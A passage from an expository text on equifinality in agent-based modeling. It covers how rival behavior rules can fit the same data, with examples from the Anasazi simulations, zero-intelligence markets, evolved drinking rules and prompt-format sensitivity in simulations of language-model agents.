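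Combining the models and treating the rule as a categorical input, as Borgonovo and colleagues did with the garbage can model, doesn't identify the true rule either. Suppose the agents in A always grab 6, those in B believe the regrowth is 60, and only the rule and the true regrowth vary. Switching the rule then never changes the output, so the rule's total-order index is 0. A modeler would normally conclude that either rule can be used. If the program also publishes the true regrowth in half of the runs, the index rises to about 0.38. The higher index shows that the choice of rule matters for predicting the effect of an announcement, but it doesn't show which rule is right. Identifying the right rule takes evidence from outside the model, such as the response to a real announcement.

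### The Artificial Anasazi

Epstein's example, the model of Anasazi farmers, has become one of the best-studied cases of equifinality. *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) simulated Long House Valley in northeastern Arizona, using reconstructed records of how much maize the land could produce each year. Each household has five members, needs 800 kilograms of maize a year, can store maize for two years and lives within 1,600 meters of its plot. When the plot no longer feeds it, the household moves to the nearest free plot. The simulated population rose and fell much as archaeologists believe the real one did, except that some simulated households remained after the real valley had emptied.

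Janssen (2009, *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*) rebuilt the Artificial Anasazi model and compared it with a much simpler estimate, in which the population each year equals the valley's carrying capacity, the number of plots that can each feed one household. Simulating the households' behavior improved the fit to the archaeological record only modestly. Most of the fit came from two parameters that adjust the carrying capacity.

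The first, the harvest adjustment, multiplies every yield, and the second sets how much harvests vary around their average. Their defaults are 1 and 0.1, but the best fit used 0.56 and 0.4. In a year of ordinary rainfall, a typical hectare in the north of the valley yields 821 kilograms before the adjustment and 460 after it. A household needs 800, so only unusually good plots can support one, and the second parameter affects how many such plots there are. When Janssen fitted the carrying-capacity estimate without any households, the best harvest adjustment was 0.56 on one measure of fit and 0.54 on another. These values nearly match the one fitted with households because both versions were fitting the same feature of the land.

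Forrest Stonedahl and Uri Wilensky later searched a wider range of parameters with a genetic algorithm, which generates new settings from the best earlier ones. They also found that changing several parameters together, each by no more than 10 percent, could produce very different histories. Gunaratne and Garibay (2020), in *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior*, built on the values from the genetic algorithm's search. These include a harvest adjustment of 0.64 and a need of 185 kilograms of maize per person, compared with Janssen's 0.56 and 160.

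The two settings use different values, but the ratio of harvest adjustment to need is almost the same, 0.00346 for Stonedahl's and 0.00350 for Janssen's. Households mostly compare what they harvest with what they need, so raising both by the same proportion does little more than change the unit in which maize is measured. Population counts alone can't determine both parameters, the same problem as with a and b in the predator and prey equations.

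Gunaratne and Garibay then varied the rule itself. They kept the rest of the model and let a program evolve new rules for choosing the next plot. It could combine nine factors by adding or subtracting them:

- features of the land, namely soil quality, dryness, last year's yield, nearby water and distance from the old plot
- features of the neighbors, namely how many there are, whether they are of similar age and whether they have similar stores of maize
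- whether the plot is in a different zone of the valley

The program could also decide which plots a household knows about: all of them, or only those known to its family, its neighbors or the most successful farmers. The team ran the search 20 times, with 50 rules in each generation and 100 generations. The score measured the gap between simulated and estimated household counts over 550 years, so lower is better. The best score from tuning parameters while keeping the nearest-plot rule was 733.6, and 15 of the 20 searches beat it. Some of the winning rules had almost nothing in common:

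| Rule for choosing the next plot | Best score in each search that found it |
|---|---|
| Move to a different zone | 715.5, 723.6, 730.5, 753.4 |
| Take the best soil | 706.3, 728.8 |
| Take the farthest plot | 728.3, 752.5 |
| Take the plot with the highest yield last year | 714.2 |
| Stay close, near many neighbors whose stores of maize differ from one's own | 701.4 |
| A weighted mix of six factors | 687.1 |

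Gunaratne and Garibay call the score a root mean squared error, but values around 700 are too large to be an average yearly error for a valley with only a couple of hundred households. The scores are probably the square root of the summed squared yearly errors. If so, the typical error was about 31 households a year for the nearest-plot rule and 29 for the best evolved rule.

The rule of moving to a different zone scored from 715.5 to 753.4 in different searches. That spread is more than half the distance between the best and worst of the 20 winners, so the rules can't be ranked by these scores. Each search also reported only the best score it found, which favors lucky runs. When Gunaratne and Garibay grouped all the evolved rules by how strongly they weighted soil quality and the number of neighbors, even the best group had a median score of 985.

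For a fairer comparison, they ran the original rule and three new ones 100 times each, with parameters drawn at random from within 5 percent of Stonedahl's values. The first new rule chose the best soil, the second combined good soil with many neighbors, and the third combined good soil with a change of zone. All three fit significantly better than the original rule of moving to the nearest plot. Within this model, that is good evidence against the claim that distance alone explains the record.

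Gunaratne and Garibay go further and say that households most likely did choose better soil and seek company. They cite archaeological signs of large, hierarchical communities across the region in this period. That evidence is independent of the model, but it doesn't show how a family in this valley chose a field. They also ranked the factors, with soil quality first, using a random forest trained to predict each rule's score from its factors. This ranking measures what affects the fit among the rules the program tried, so it has the same limitation as a sensitivity index.

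The fit covers only the total number of households, which is weak evidence of where each one farmed. Gunaratne and Garibay acknowledge that they didn't test whether the rules reproduce the pattern of settlement on the map. They also assumed that every household follows the same rule.

Epstein's conclusion that something besides subsistence drove the last families out depends more on crop yields than on the rule for choosing plots, because it requires that the land could still have fed some households at the end.

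The Village simulation models farming households in another part of the Southwest. *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest* argues that a population model with no individual agents, minimally changed to fit the region, would behave very much like an early version of Village. In both, the population grows until it reaches the number of people the land can support.

### Traders who bid at random

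Markets are an even more extreme example because the rival rule involves no thought. Economists had often attributed market efficiency to traders rationally pursuing their own profit. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that name random prices.

*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes an experiment in which Gode and Sunder compared business students with two kinds of trading program. The twelve traders were either buyers, who each knew what a unit was worth to them, or sellers, who knew what it cost them. At any moment a buyer could bid or a seller could make an offer, and a trade took place when a bid equalled or exceeded an offer. The unconstrained programs picked any whole number from 1 to 200 as their price. The constrained programs did the same but could not buy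 above their value or sell below their cost.

Efficiency here is the traders' total gains as a share of the largest gains possible. Suppose two buyers value a unit at 120 and 80, and two sellers have costs of 60 and 100. The largest possible gain is 60, from a single trade between the buyer at 120 and the seller at 60. If the buyer at 120 instead trades with the seller at 100, and the buyer at 80 with the seller at 60, each trade creates a gain of 20, for a total of 40 and an efficiency of 67 percent. Without the constraint, the buyer at 80 could also buy from the seller at 100, which would reduce total gains by 20. The constraint prevents such losses by keeping the price between the seller's cost and the buyer's value.

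The constrained programs and the students both reached about 99 percent efficiency, and the unconstrained programs reached about 90 percent. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came largely from the structure of the auction rather than from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. High efficiency in a real market is therefore weak evidence that its traders are rational. Gode and Sunder treat the ban on losses as part of the market, but sensible traders could equally impose it on themselves.

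The students and the programs did differ on a finer measure, the gap between what traders earned and what theory predicted. This gap showed a slight tendency to shrink from one trading day to the next in the human markets, but not among the random traders, which have no memory.

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, found a more serious difference in markets with asymmetric supply and demand, where the average price that random traders pay can be far from the equilibrium price, at which supply equals demand. Gode and Sunder's markets had been roughly symmetric. Suppose four sellers each have one unit that costs them 50, and two buyers value a unit at 150. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to 50. But constrained random buyers bid anything from 1 to 150, and random sellers ask anything from 50 to 200, so they can trade at any price from 50 to 150, and the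 average stays well above 50.

Cliff and Bruten showed that probability theory predicts the size of the error, and they called the original result an artifact of the experimental conditions. Their criticism applies more to price than to efficiency. In the example, both buyers get a unit and the market realizes all the possible gains, even though the price is wrong. Random and intelligent traders can thus be equifinal in efficiency but easy to distinguish by price. Cliff and Bruten's own traders learn a little by adjusting their profit margins in response to the bids and trades around them, and they came significantly closer to the human results.

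The efficiency result also depends on traders being able to keep drawing new random prices. Gode and Sunder's programs could do this, so a buyer who valued a unit at 120 and bid 5 lost little by it. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* found that without redrawing, refusing to trade at a loss was no longer enough to make the market efficient. Compared with random trading, learning greatly increased efficiency when traders could not redraw their prices and slightly reduced it when they could. Another replication, *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, also traced the original results to an unnoticed assumption about the trading procedure. This fits Galán and colleagues' definition of an artifact, since a procedural detail determined whether learning made the market more efficient.

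Models with random traders match some features of real markets closely. Ladley describes a model by J. Doyne Farmer and colleagues in which orders arrive at random, at rates estimated from London Stock Exchange data. The model explained 96 percent of the variance in the spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest a seller will accept. Reproducing the spread is therefore little evidence for a model with sophisticated traders.

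## How can rival rules be told apart?

Cliff and Bruten could distinguish random traders from human ones because they looked at prices as well as efficiency. Modelers can look for such differences in several ways, from a few extra runs to a field experiment. These methods compare only the rules that somebody has thought of, so the modeler first needs a good list of candidates.

### Searching for rivals

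People who write rules by hand rarely produce more than a few. Inverse generative social science, the approach Epstein proposed for finding whole families of rules, leaves this job to a search program. Gunaratne and Garibay's search for farming rules was an early example. The search has five steps:

1. The modeler lists building blocks, which are the quantities a rule may use and the operations that may join them.
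2. The program combines the blocks at random into a few hundred rules.
3. It puts each rule into the simulation and runs it, usually with several random seeds.
4. It scores each rule by how closely the output matches the target pattern.
5. It selects the better rules and makes new ones from them, either by changing a part at random or by swapping parts between two rules. It then returns to step 3 until the scores stop improving.

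For example, swapping the second parts of "desire × autonomy" and "desire + habit" gives "desire × habit" and "desire + autonomy".

Vu, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Can Social Norms Explain Long-Term Trends in Alcohol Use?*, applied this method to New York State. On any day, each of 1,000 simulated adults either repeats a recent day's drinking out of habit or makes a deliberate decision. The program evolved the formula for the deliberate decision from four main quantities:

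- desire, which reflects how the agent drank at the start
- the descriptive norm, which is how much the agent thinks similar people drink
- the injunctive norm, which is how acceptable society finds that much drinking
- autonomy, which is how far the agent ignores norms

The targets were the share of people who drink, the average amount drunk and the number of drinking days from 1985 to 2010. For each year, the team divided the gap between the simulated and real values by the combined uncertainty of the data and the model. A rule's score was the largest of these ratios, so lower is better, and each rule was scored separately for men and women. The team also counted the parts of each formula, because long formulas are hard to interpret and can fit noise.

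With three goals, no single rule is best. One rule dominates another if it is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. The search ran for 45 generations of 500 rules, at about three hours per generation, and ended with 157 rules that no other rule dominated.

### Removing the behavior

The easiest test is to take the behavior out of the model and see how much of the fit remains. Janssen did this by comparing the Artificial Anasazi model with the valley's carrying capacity. The search for drinking rules produced its own baseline, a formula containing only desire, so agents carry on much as they started.

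| Formula | Parts | Score for men | Score for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire only, with parameters fitted to men | 10 | 1.136 | 1.250 |
| Desire only, with parameters fitted to women | 10 | 1.482 | 0.628 |
| Original theory with norms, fitted to women | 42 | 1.391 | 0.602 |
| Original theory with norms, fitted to both | 42 | 1.338 | 0.681 |
| Evolved rule that the team singled out | 35 | 0.766 | 0.667 |
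| Longest evolved rule | 105 | 0.763 | 4.791 |

For women, the baseline does better than the rule the team singled out. The original theory does slightly better than the baseline, but only with the parameters that fit women best, so these data give little reason to think that norms shaped women's drinking. The evidence for norms comes mainly from men, for whom the evolved rule does much better than either baseline. Even that evidence is modest, because modelers who use this kind of score to reject settings usually do so only above about 3. By that standard they would reject only the longest rule in the table, and only for women.

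An earlier search, on drinking in the United States as a whole, gave a similar result. In *Toward inverse generative social science using multi-objective genetic programming*, Vu, Probst and colleagues (2019) ended with eight rules and refitted the parameters of each. The best rule had an error of 0.395 and made drinking depend on the pleasure an agent gets from it and on autonomy, but not on norms. A more complicated rule that included both kinds of norm had an error of 0.407. The team argued that this difference was too small to reject injunctive norms as an explanation.

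When a baseline fits a pattern well, the pattern is weak evidence about behavior, but the behavior may still be present. New Yorkers may pay close attention to norms that happened to change little, and any rule that keeps habits constant will match a nearly flat trend. The same problem weakened the team's check on the years 2011 to 2015, which they had held back from the search. Drinking changed less in those years, so some of the simplest rules did relatively well.

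### Recovering a known rule

Before trusting a method to choose between rules on real data, a modeler can test it on simulated data. The modeler generates many datasets with rule A, applies the method to each with both A and B as candidates, and records which rule it selects. The modeler then does the same with data from rule B. If the method often selects B when A produced the data, its selection of B on real data is weak evidence for B.

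Greig, Major and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Logic for Agent-Based Models from Domain Independent Primitives*, tried to recover agents' rules with a search program that had only general building blocks, such as addition, square roots and "less than", and no theory. The first target was a standard flocking model, in which each bird adjusts its velocity to that of its neighbors, avoids very close birds and drifts toward the wider group. One run with 1,400 birds over 25 time steps gave 35,000 examples of what a bird perceived and how it then moved.

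The search took about eight hours. Its total squared error fell from 193.6 at an early stage, when the birds still flew at different speeds, to 3.558. The evolved formula looks nothing like the original, but collecting its terms shows that it gives almost the same weight to each input:

| Input | Weight in the original | Weight in the evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors' velocity | 1 | 1 |
| The bird's own velocity | 0.875 | 0.874 |
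| Position of birds very close by | −0.094 | −0.098 |
| Position of the wider group | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |

The table sets the weight on neighbors' velocity to 1 because the data could determine only the ratios between the weights. The original rule adds up the four terms and then rescales the result to a speed of 5, so doubling every weight changes nothing. Such weights are structurally unidentifiable, meaning that even unlimited, perfect data could not determine them. Parameters can also be practically unidentifiable, meaning that perfect data would determine them but the available data are too few or too noisy.

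The derivatives that *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* uses to speed up calibration (fitting parameters to data) can also help modelers find structural problems. If the derivatives of all recorded outputs are zero in a direction that changes several parameters together, the data can't distinguish nearby settings along that direction, to a first approximation. Scaling all four flocking weights by the same factor is one such direction.

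Greig and colleagues' second target was a model of opinions between 0 and 1, in which two agents move closer together only if their opinions differ by less than 0.2. The best rule from the original search had an error of 0.051. In ten further searches, three got stuck without finding a good rule, while one reproduced the target almost exactly. Its rule tested whether one divided by the squared difference was greater than about 25, which is the same condition because 1 / 0.2² = 25. The two rules are therefore different programs that express the same theory. When the team added noise to the training data, performance dropped abruptly at noise levels of 0.3 and 0.6, probably because the noise hid essential features of the rule.

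These searches fitted the rule to every agent's individual moves, data that most social scientists don't have. Recovering the rule is harder when the data contain only totals. Senanayake and Kieu, in *Inverse Generative Approach for Identifying Agent-Based Models from Stochastic Primitives*, tested this with a simulated train station. Passengers chose an exit at random, with odds that depended on how close their age was to that of people near each exit. The data were the number of people leaving through each exit over time in a single run.

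The search recovered the true rule, whose best error was 4,446, compared with 4,926 for a rule that sent everyone to the nearest exit. But when Senanayake and Kieu ran the leading rules 100 times each, the nearest-exit rule had the lower average error, at 7,710 compared with 8,844 for the true rule. The true rule's 4,446 came from a lucky run, about three standard deviations better than the rule's average.

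Senanayake and Kieu suspect that the search fit the peculiarities of one run because it relied on a single target run. The error measure probably contributed. Suppose 100 people each toss a coin to choose between two exits. The number using the first exit has a variance of 25 across runs. The average squared difference between two runs of this true rule is 50, because both runs vary. A false rule that always sends exactly 50 people to each exit has an average squared error of 25 against runs of the true rule. Squared error against one target run can therefore favor a rule that is less random than the true one, even after many repetitions.

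A successful recovery test shows only that the method can find the right rule when that rule is among the candidates and the data contain no errors that the simulation leaves out. Real data may not meet either condition.

### Requiring several patterns at once

A rule that matches one pattern by luck may fail on another. Ecologists developed this idea into pattern-oriented modeling, which Volker Grimm and colleagues set out in 2005. The modeler collects several patterns from the real system, preferably of different kinds, such as population size, where members live and how individuals respond to danger. Each candidate rule must then reproduce all of them with the same parameter values. Even crude patterns can be useful. If a wrong rule has a one-in-five chance of matching each of three unrelated patterns, it has a one-in-125 chance of matching all three.

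Steven Railsback and Bret Harvey compared three rules in 2002 to find out how trout choose where to feed. They simulated fish that went where they would grow fastest, fish that went where they were safest, and fish that weighed growth against safety by estimating their chances of surviving to reproductive size. Only the last rule reproduced all six patterns taken from studies of real trout.

The modeler usually proposes just a few candidate rules. Vu and colleagues describe a study of Scottish farming that tested 16 models, one for each combination of including or leaving out four mechanisms.

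The approach also helps to choose between parameter values. Choi, Crooks and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing equifinality in agent-based modeling*, simulated people walking through a building and calibrated the model in stages against three outcomes: how many grid cells each person crossed, how many people were in each cell of a fine grid over time, and the same count on a coarser grid. Calibrating in stages also reduces computation. To avoid overfitting, they selected the parameter values with which the model most accurately predicted data they had not used for fitting.

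Additional patterns help only if the rival rules predict different results for them. The coarse and fine pedestrian counts, for instance, overlap a great deal. In the shared-stock example, even a full record of every agent's harvest was consistent with both greed and mistaken belief.

### Approximate Bayesian model choice

Matching several patterns gives each rule a pass or a fail. Approximate Bayesian model choice turns this into a probability for each rule:

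1. Give each rule a prior probability, which is how likely it seems before looking at the data.
2. Draw parameter values for each rule from their assumed ranges and run the simulation.
3. Accept the run if its summary statistics, the numbers that describe the patterns, are close enough to the real ones.
4. If the rules have equal priors and equal numbers of runs, estimate each rule's probability as its share of the accepted runs.

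In this invented example, each rule gets 10,000 runs:

| | Runs that match the first pattern | Runs that match both patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 120 | 3 |
| Rule B | 40 | 35 |
| Probability of A | 120 / 160 = 0.75 | 3 / 38 = 0.08 |
| Probability of B | 40 / 160 = 0.25 | 35 / 38 = 0.92 |

Rule A is better at producing the first pattern, but it rarely produces both patterns together. If rule B is the true one, a modeler who checked only the first pattern would have favored the wrong rule.

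B's probability of 0.92 is imprecise. With other random seeds, anywhere from one to six runs of A might have matched instead of three, which would put B's probability between 0.85 and 0.97. The probability also depends on the parameter ranges and on which rules are compared. If the modeler doubles the range for B and none of the added values fit, only about half as many of its runs will match, and its probability will fall to about 0.85. Only 35 of B's 10,000 runs matched both patterns. If a third rule matched them in 700 runs, its probability would be 0.95 and B's would be 0.05.

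A more serious objection is that the summary statistics may discard the information needed to choose between rules. Suppose ten households in each of 100 villages decide whether to plant a new crop. Under rule A, every household tosses a fair coin. Under rule B, the first household tosses a coin and the other nine copy it. In the real data, all ten households planted the crop in 50 villages, and none did in the other 50. Rule A can't plausibly explain this, because it makes a village unanimous only 1 time in 512.

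But suppose the modeler summarizes the data only by the average number of planters per village, which is 5, and accepts runs with an average from 4.9 to 5.1. About 4,930 of 10,000 runs of A will pass, compared with 2,360 of B, so A, the wrong rule, gets a probability of 0.68. Running more simulations won't help. Recovery tests would have revealed the problem, because with this summary the method selects A for about 38 percent of the datasets that B generates.

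If the coin were biased, the average would be a sensible summary for estimating the bias, because it would contain all the information in the data about the size of the bias under either rule. In 2011 the statistician Christian Robert and three colleagues warned that summaries that are ideal for estimating the parameters within each model can still be inadequate for choosing between models. The remedy here is to add a summary that differs between the rules, such as the share of unanimous villages, and repeat the recovery test.

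### Keeping every model that fits

If several models remain, the modeler can use all of them. *The future of distributed models* (Beven and Binley, 1992) introduced a procedure for this called generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE). The modeler runs a simulation with many parameter sets, scores each one against the record and discards those that score below a chosen threshold. The modeler then makes predictions with all the remaining sets, gives more weight to those that fit better, and reports the range of predictions.

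Vu and colleagues argue that forecasts of a policy's effects should ideally use all the surviving models, because policymakers need to know if some predict more drinking and others less. In the shared-stock example, a forecast using both rules would give a range of 0 to 60 for the stock after the announcement. A forecast from either rule alone would hide the disagreement between them.

Statisticians objected to how GLUE computes its ranges. A formal likelihood is the probability of the observed data under given parameter values, and calculating it requires a statistical description of the errors. GLUE also allows informal likelihoods, such as the share of the variation in a river's flow that the model explains. Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues argue in *Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method* (2008) that the method fails to achieve its purpose when modelers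 use an informal likelihood. A conference paper with the same title (2008) shows the problem in a simple linear model of rainfall and runoff, for which accepted statistical methods give different ranges from GLUE's.

An invented model of this kind shows what is at stake. Each day's flow is θ times the rainfall plus a random error, and the true value of θ is 1. If the rainfall has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, and the error has a variance of 1, then over a long record:

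```
share of variation explained = 0.8 − (θ − 1)²
```

With a threshold of 0.7, GLUE keeps every θ from 0.68 to 1.32, whether the record covers 100 days or 10,000. A standard statistical interval narrows from about 0.91–1.09 after 100 days to 0.99–1.01 after 10,000. On this evidence the critics are right, because a hundred times more data ought to give a more precise answer.

Beven replies that errors in environmental data are rarely this simple. Suppose the rain gauge always records 20 percent too little. The θ that best fits the faulty record is 1.25, and after 10,000 days the standard interval runs from 1.24 to 1.26. It excludes the true value of 1 because its error model doesn't allow for a faulty gauge. GLUE's range is now about 0.85 to 1.65, which includes the true value.

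GLUE succeeds here only because its threshold is low enough. At 0.79 instead of 0.7, its range would be about 1.13 to 1.38, which also excludes the true value, and GLUE has no rule for choosing the threshold. Beven proposed an extended version to make it more rigorous. Before running the model, the modeler decides how far each prediction may reasonably be from the observation, given what is known about errors in the data, and then rejects any model outside these limits. This makes the choice explicit, though the modeler still has to make it. A statistician who thought the gauge might be biased could also add that possible bias to the formal error model.

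### Evidence about individuals

All the methods so far compare outputs, and some rivals produce nearly identical outputs. Chesney, Jaffer and Pasley (2024), in *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest*, argue that infinitely many rules can produce any macro pattern perfectly, so the output alone cannot be used to choose between them. They compare this to a die loaded to favor six, which might still show each face equally often if thrown against a certain slope.

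One demonstration of the problem used a well-known model of riots. In the original rule, citizens riot if their grievance, minus their aversion to risk times the estimated chance of arrest, exceeds a small threshold. Using 122,160 records of simulated agents, a search program found another rule with a balanced accuracy of 98.07 percent, a measure that weights rioters and non-rioters equally. When plotted, the resulting riots looked much like those from the original model.

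The evolved rule doesn't include risk aversion. It lets free citizens riot only if there are no police nearby or the estimated chance of arrest is zero. If people lost their fear of arrest, so that risk aversion dropped to zero, everyone with enough grievance would riot under the original rule, even in front of the police, but would still hold back under the evolved rule. Anyone using the evolved rule to plan policing would be badly wrong in that situation.

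Chesney and colleagues still favor the method, but as exploratory research that produces candidate theories for later testing. They also note that anyone who tests enough random ideas will find some that look real by chance. The New York search covered up to 22,500 candidates, and some of its more complicated rules fitted much worse on the held-back years.

Chesney and colleagues and Epstein also require a rule to be plausible as a description of human thinking. The evolved rule that Vu and colleagues singled out does poorly on this criterion because it makes people drink less when those around them drink more, especially people with low autonomy, who should be the most likely to conform. Reviews of earlier studies consistently find the opposite. Vu and colleagues therefore concluded that the original theory agrees better with the wider evidence, although the evolved rule fits the trends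 better. They could not say whether the strange result was a real finding or an artifact.

Competing rules can guide the design of new experiments, as Epstein notes in *Inverse Generative Social Science*. For example, a modeler can simulate possible interventions under every surviving rule and choose one where the rules' predictions differ most, relative to the variation between replicates.

In the village example, suppose an official persuades the first household in each village to plant the crop. Under rule A, the average number of planters rises from 5 to 5.5, because the other nine households still toss coins. Under rule B, it rises to 10. The official can tell the rules apart from the average alone, even though that summary misled the Bayesian method. With language-model agents, a modeler can intervene in a similar way by changing the prompt.

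Interventions have weaknesses too. Persuading the first household may make the others suspicious, so that they stop copying it. The official would then be testing a rule that the intervention had changed. A response in a few villages may not carry over to a whole country. Some interventions would be unethical, such as causing a bank run to see how depositors react.

### When existing data cannot decide

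Bayes' rule shows when more analysis of the same data is useless:

```
P(A | data)     P(data | A)     P(A)
-----------  =  -----------  ×  ----
P(B | data)     P(data | B)     P(B)
```

If two rules give the same probability to every possible set of recorded data, the middle ratio is 1, and the modeler's beliefs about the rules don't change. Adding replicates, collecting a longer record of the same kind or using a better search algorithm doesn't help. The shared-stock example is like this until the announcement. If the parameters are uncertain, the ratio can differ from 1 merely because the modeler chose a wider parameter range for one rule, and that difference isn't evidence about the agents.

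Rival rules that perform almost equally well can be told apart in principle, but the data may cover too few years. The drinking simulation had to match 26 years of data, and the best two kinds of rule in the national study differed by a hundredth of a unit, which could easily be noise. More years would help only if the rules predict different trends.

Nobody can experiment on the past to see how the Anasazi families would have responded to a better harvest. Archaeologists may still find new kinds of evidence, such as which fields the families farmed in a given decade. The evolved rules that favor good soil predict different fields from those that favor a change of zone.

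## How much do simulations of language-model agents depend on their setup?

In a simulation of language-model agents, nobody has written down the behavior rules, which makes rival rules harder to compare. An agent's behavior depends instead on the model and its settings, the persona, the wording of the instructions, the record of earlier rounds and the order in which agents act.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) divides setup choices into design choices, which change the simulated system, and representation choices, which change only how the same information appears in the prompt.

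| Part of the setup | Design choice | Representation choice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which model, and how random its replies are | None |
| Persona | The agent's goals, beliefs and background | Prose, bullet points or a table |
| Instructions | The actions open to an agent | The order of the instructions, or the names of the agents |
| Memory | How many rounds the agent remembers | The same history as a transcript or a summary |
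| Order of interaction | Whether agents take fixed turns | Which agent speaks first |

Representation choices are mostly what Galán and colleagues call accessory assumptions, and modelers rarely mean them to matter. Some design choices are accessory too, but others, such as how much people remember, may be part of the theory. The choice of language model is accessory if the agents stand for people, because no social theory depends on which company's model the researcher used. If the simulation is about AI agents themselves, that choice may be the main question.

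### What a full analysis would cost

In principle, a modeler could treat all these choices as categorical inputs and compute Sobol' indices, as Borgonovo and colleagues did for the garbage can model. The main obstacle is the price. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), the journal version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, considers a simulation in which 100 agents each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, so one run takes 100,000 calls to the model. If each call uses 100 tokens of input and 100 of output (a token is a word or part of one), a run would have cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model at June 2025 prices and $100 with the more capable GPT-4.1.

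At these prices, the 300,000-run Saltelli design for 13 inputs would cost $1.5 million with the cheaper model and $30 million with GPT-4.1. Even a sweep of two parameters, with ten values each and ten replicates, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheaper model and $100,000 with GPT-4.1. Larooij and Törnberg put the GPT-4.1 figure for this sweep at half a million dollars, which doesn't match their own numbers. Most of the 35 studies in their review relied on a single run.

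Sensitivity analysis of these simulations would still be difficult if language models cost less to run. A prompt can be worded in endless ways, so an index for wording depends on which wordings the modeler lists, just as an index for the choice of rule depends on which rules are listed. Language models also usually sample their replies at random without using the simulation's seed, so reusing that seed doesn't keep chance out of the total-order indices.

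### One persona in three formats

Ye and colleagues kept their simulations small and changed one setup choice at a time. The first was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two agents simultaneously chose whether to cooperate or defect. Each got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Both agents used the same model and persona, and the team did 30 runs per condition with each of four models.

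The persona describes a strategic participant who tries to maximize its long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the opponent's play and stays competitive. The team wrote it as two sentences of prose, as a list of four bullet points, and as a table with the same four points next to labels such as "Goal" and "Style". GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2 percent of the time with the prose version and 97.0 percent with the table. With the list, they cooperated 23.0 percent of the time and earned about 1.5 points less per round than with the prose.

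| Change in cooperation, in percentage points | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From prose to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| From prose to table | −1.2 | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| From list to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

The list differs slightly in meaning from the prose, which mentions competitiveness only in passing. But the table contains the same four phrases as the list, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 74 points more often with the table, so for that model the labels and layout caused the difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated at similar rates with the list and the table, and less with both than with prose. A modeler therefore can't assume that a format that is safe for one model will be safe for another.

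Other choices mattered less. Describing the game in moral terms, as a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points compared with the standard description. Among the other models, framing had the largest effect on Gemini, a shift of 9.0 points that was not statistically significant. Whether the game's history was presented as a table or a story, and with or without summary statistics, had a significant effect only on GPT-5.2, of at most 6.2 points.

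The framing result also shows a sensitivity that the team did not set out to test. Because cooperation can't exceed 100 percent, a rise of 19.3 points means that GPT-5.2 cooperated at most 80.7 percent of the time under the standard description. Agents with the same prose persona cooperated 98.2 percent of the time in the persona experiment. The rates probably differ because the standard description includes a goal of maximizing total points, while the persona experiment's description does not.

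### When interaction amplifies a difference

A small change in one agent's behavior can grow when other agents react to it. Suppose an agent cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the game, but also defects by accident in 1 percent of rounds. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it cooperates 99 percent of the time. If a new persona format raises the accident rate to 5 percent, this falls to 95 percent. When two such agents play each other for ten rounds, the same change lowers cooperation from about 91 to 65 percent, because one accident ends cooperation on both sides.

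To measure this in real models, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, choose at random, and copy the model's last move. They averaged the size of the shift over these four opponents and compared that average with the shift when two language-model agents played each other.

| Model | Prose to list, fixed opponents | Prose to list, two agents | Prose to table, fixed opponents | Prose to table, two agents |
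|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction amplified the effect of changing from prose to a list in three models and dampened it in DeepSeek V3.2. It amplified the effect of changing from prose to a table only in Gemini, dampened it in GPT-5.2 and Claude, and made no detectable difference in DeepSeek.

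The GPT-5.2 figures for the table show why a stable macro pattern can mislead. Pairs of agents cooperated almost all the time with either format, so a modeler who tested only pairs would conclude that the formats are interchangeable. Against fixed opponents, however, switching formats changed cooperation by an average of 58.9 points. This is another example of equifinality, since two different ways of playing produce the same level of cooperation between copies but different levels against other opponents.

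In this comparison, the prompt describes the opponent as another model-driven player with the same framing when two agents play, but as following an unknown fixed policy when the opponent is a fixed strategy. Some of the amplification or dampening could come from this difference in wording, for example if a model cooperates more with a copy of itself.

### An echo chamber of 100 agents

In their second simulation, Ye and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity in a network. A hundred agents used a simulated social media site for 15 rounds, each with a fixed opinion on stricter regulation of advanced AI, from strongly opposed to strongly in favor. An active agent saw up to five recent posts from its neighbors and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Because opinions were fixed, the simulation could show only who interacted with whom.

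The main measure was assortativity:

```
assortativity = (within − expected) / (1 − expected)
```

Here "within" is the share of replies and reposts that stay inside an opinion group, and "expected" is the share that would do so if agents chose targets regardless of opinion. If the shares are 0.40 and 0.25, assortativity is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2. A value of 1 means that all replies and reposts stay inside a group.

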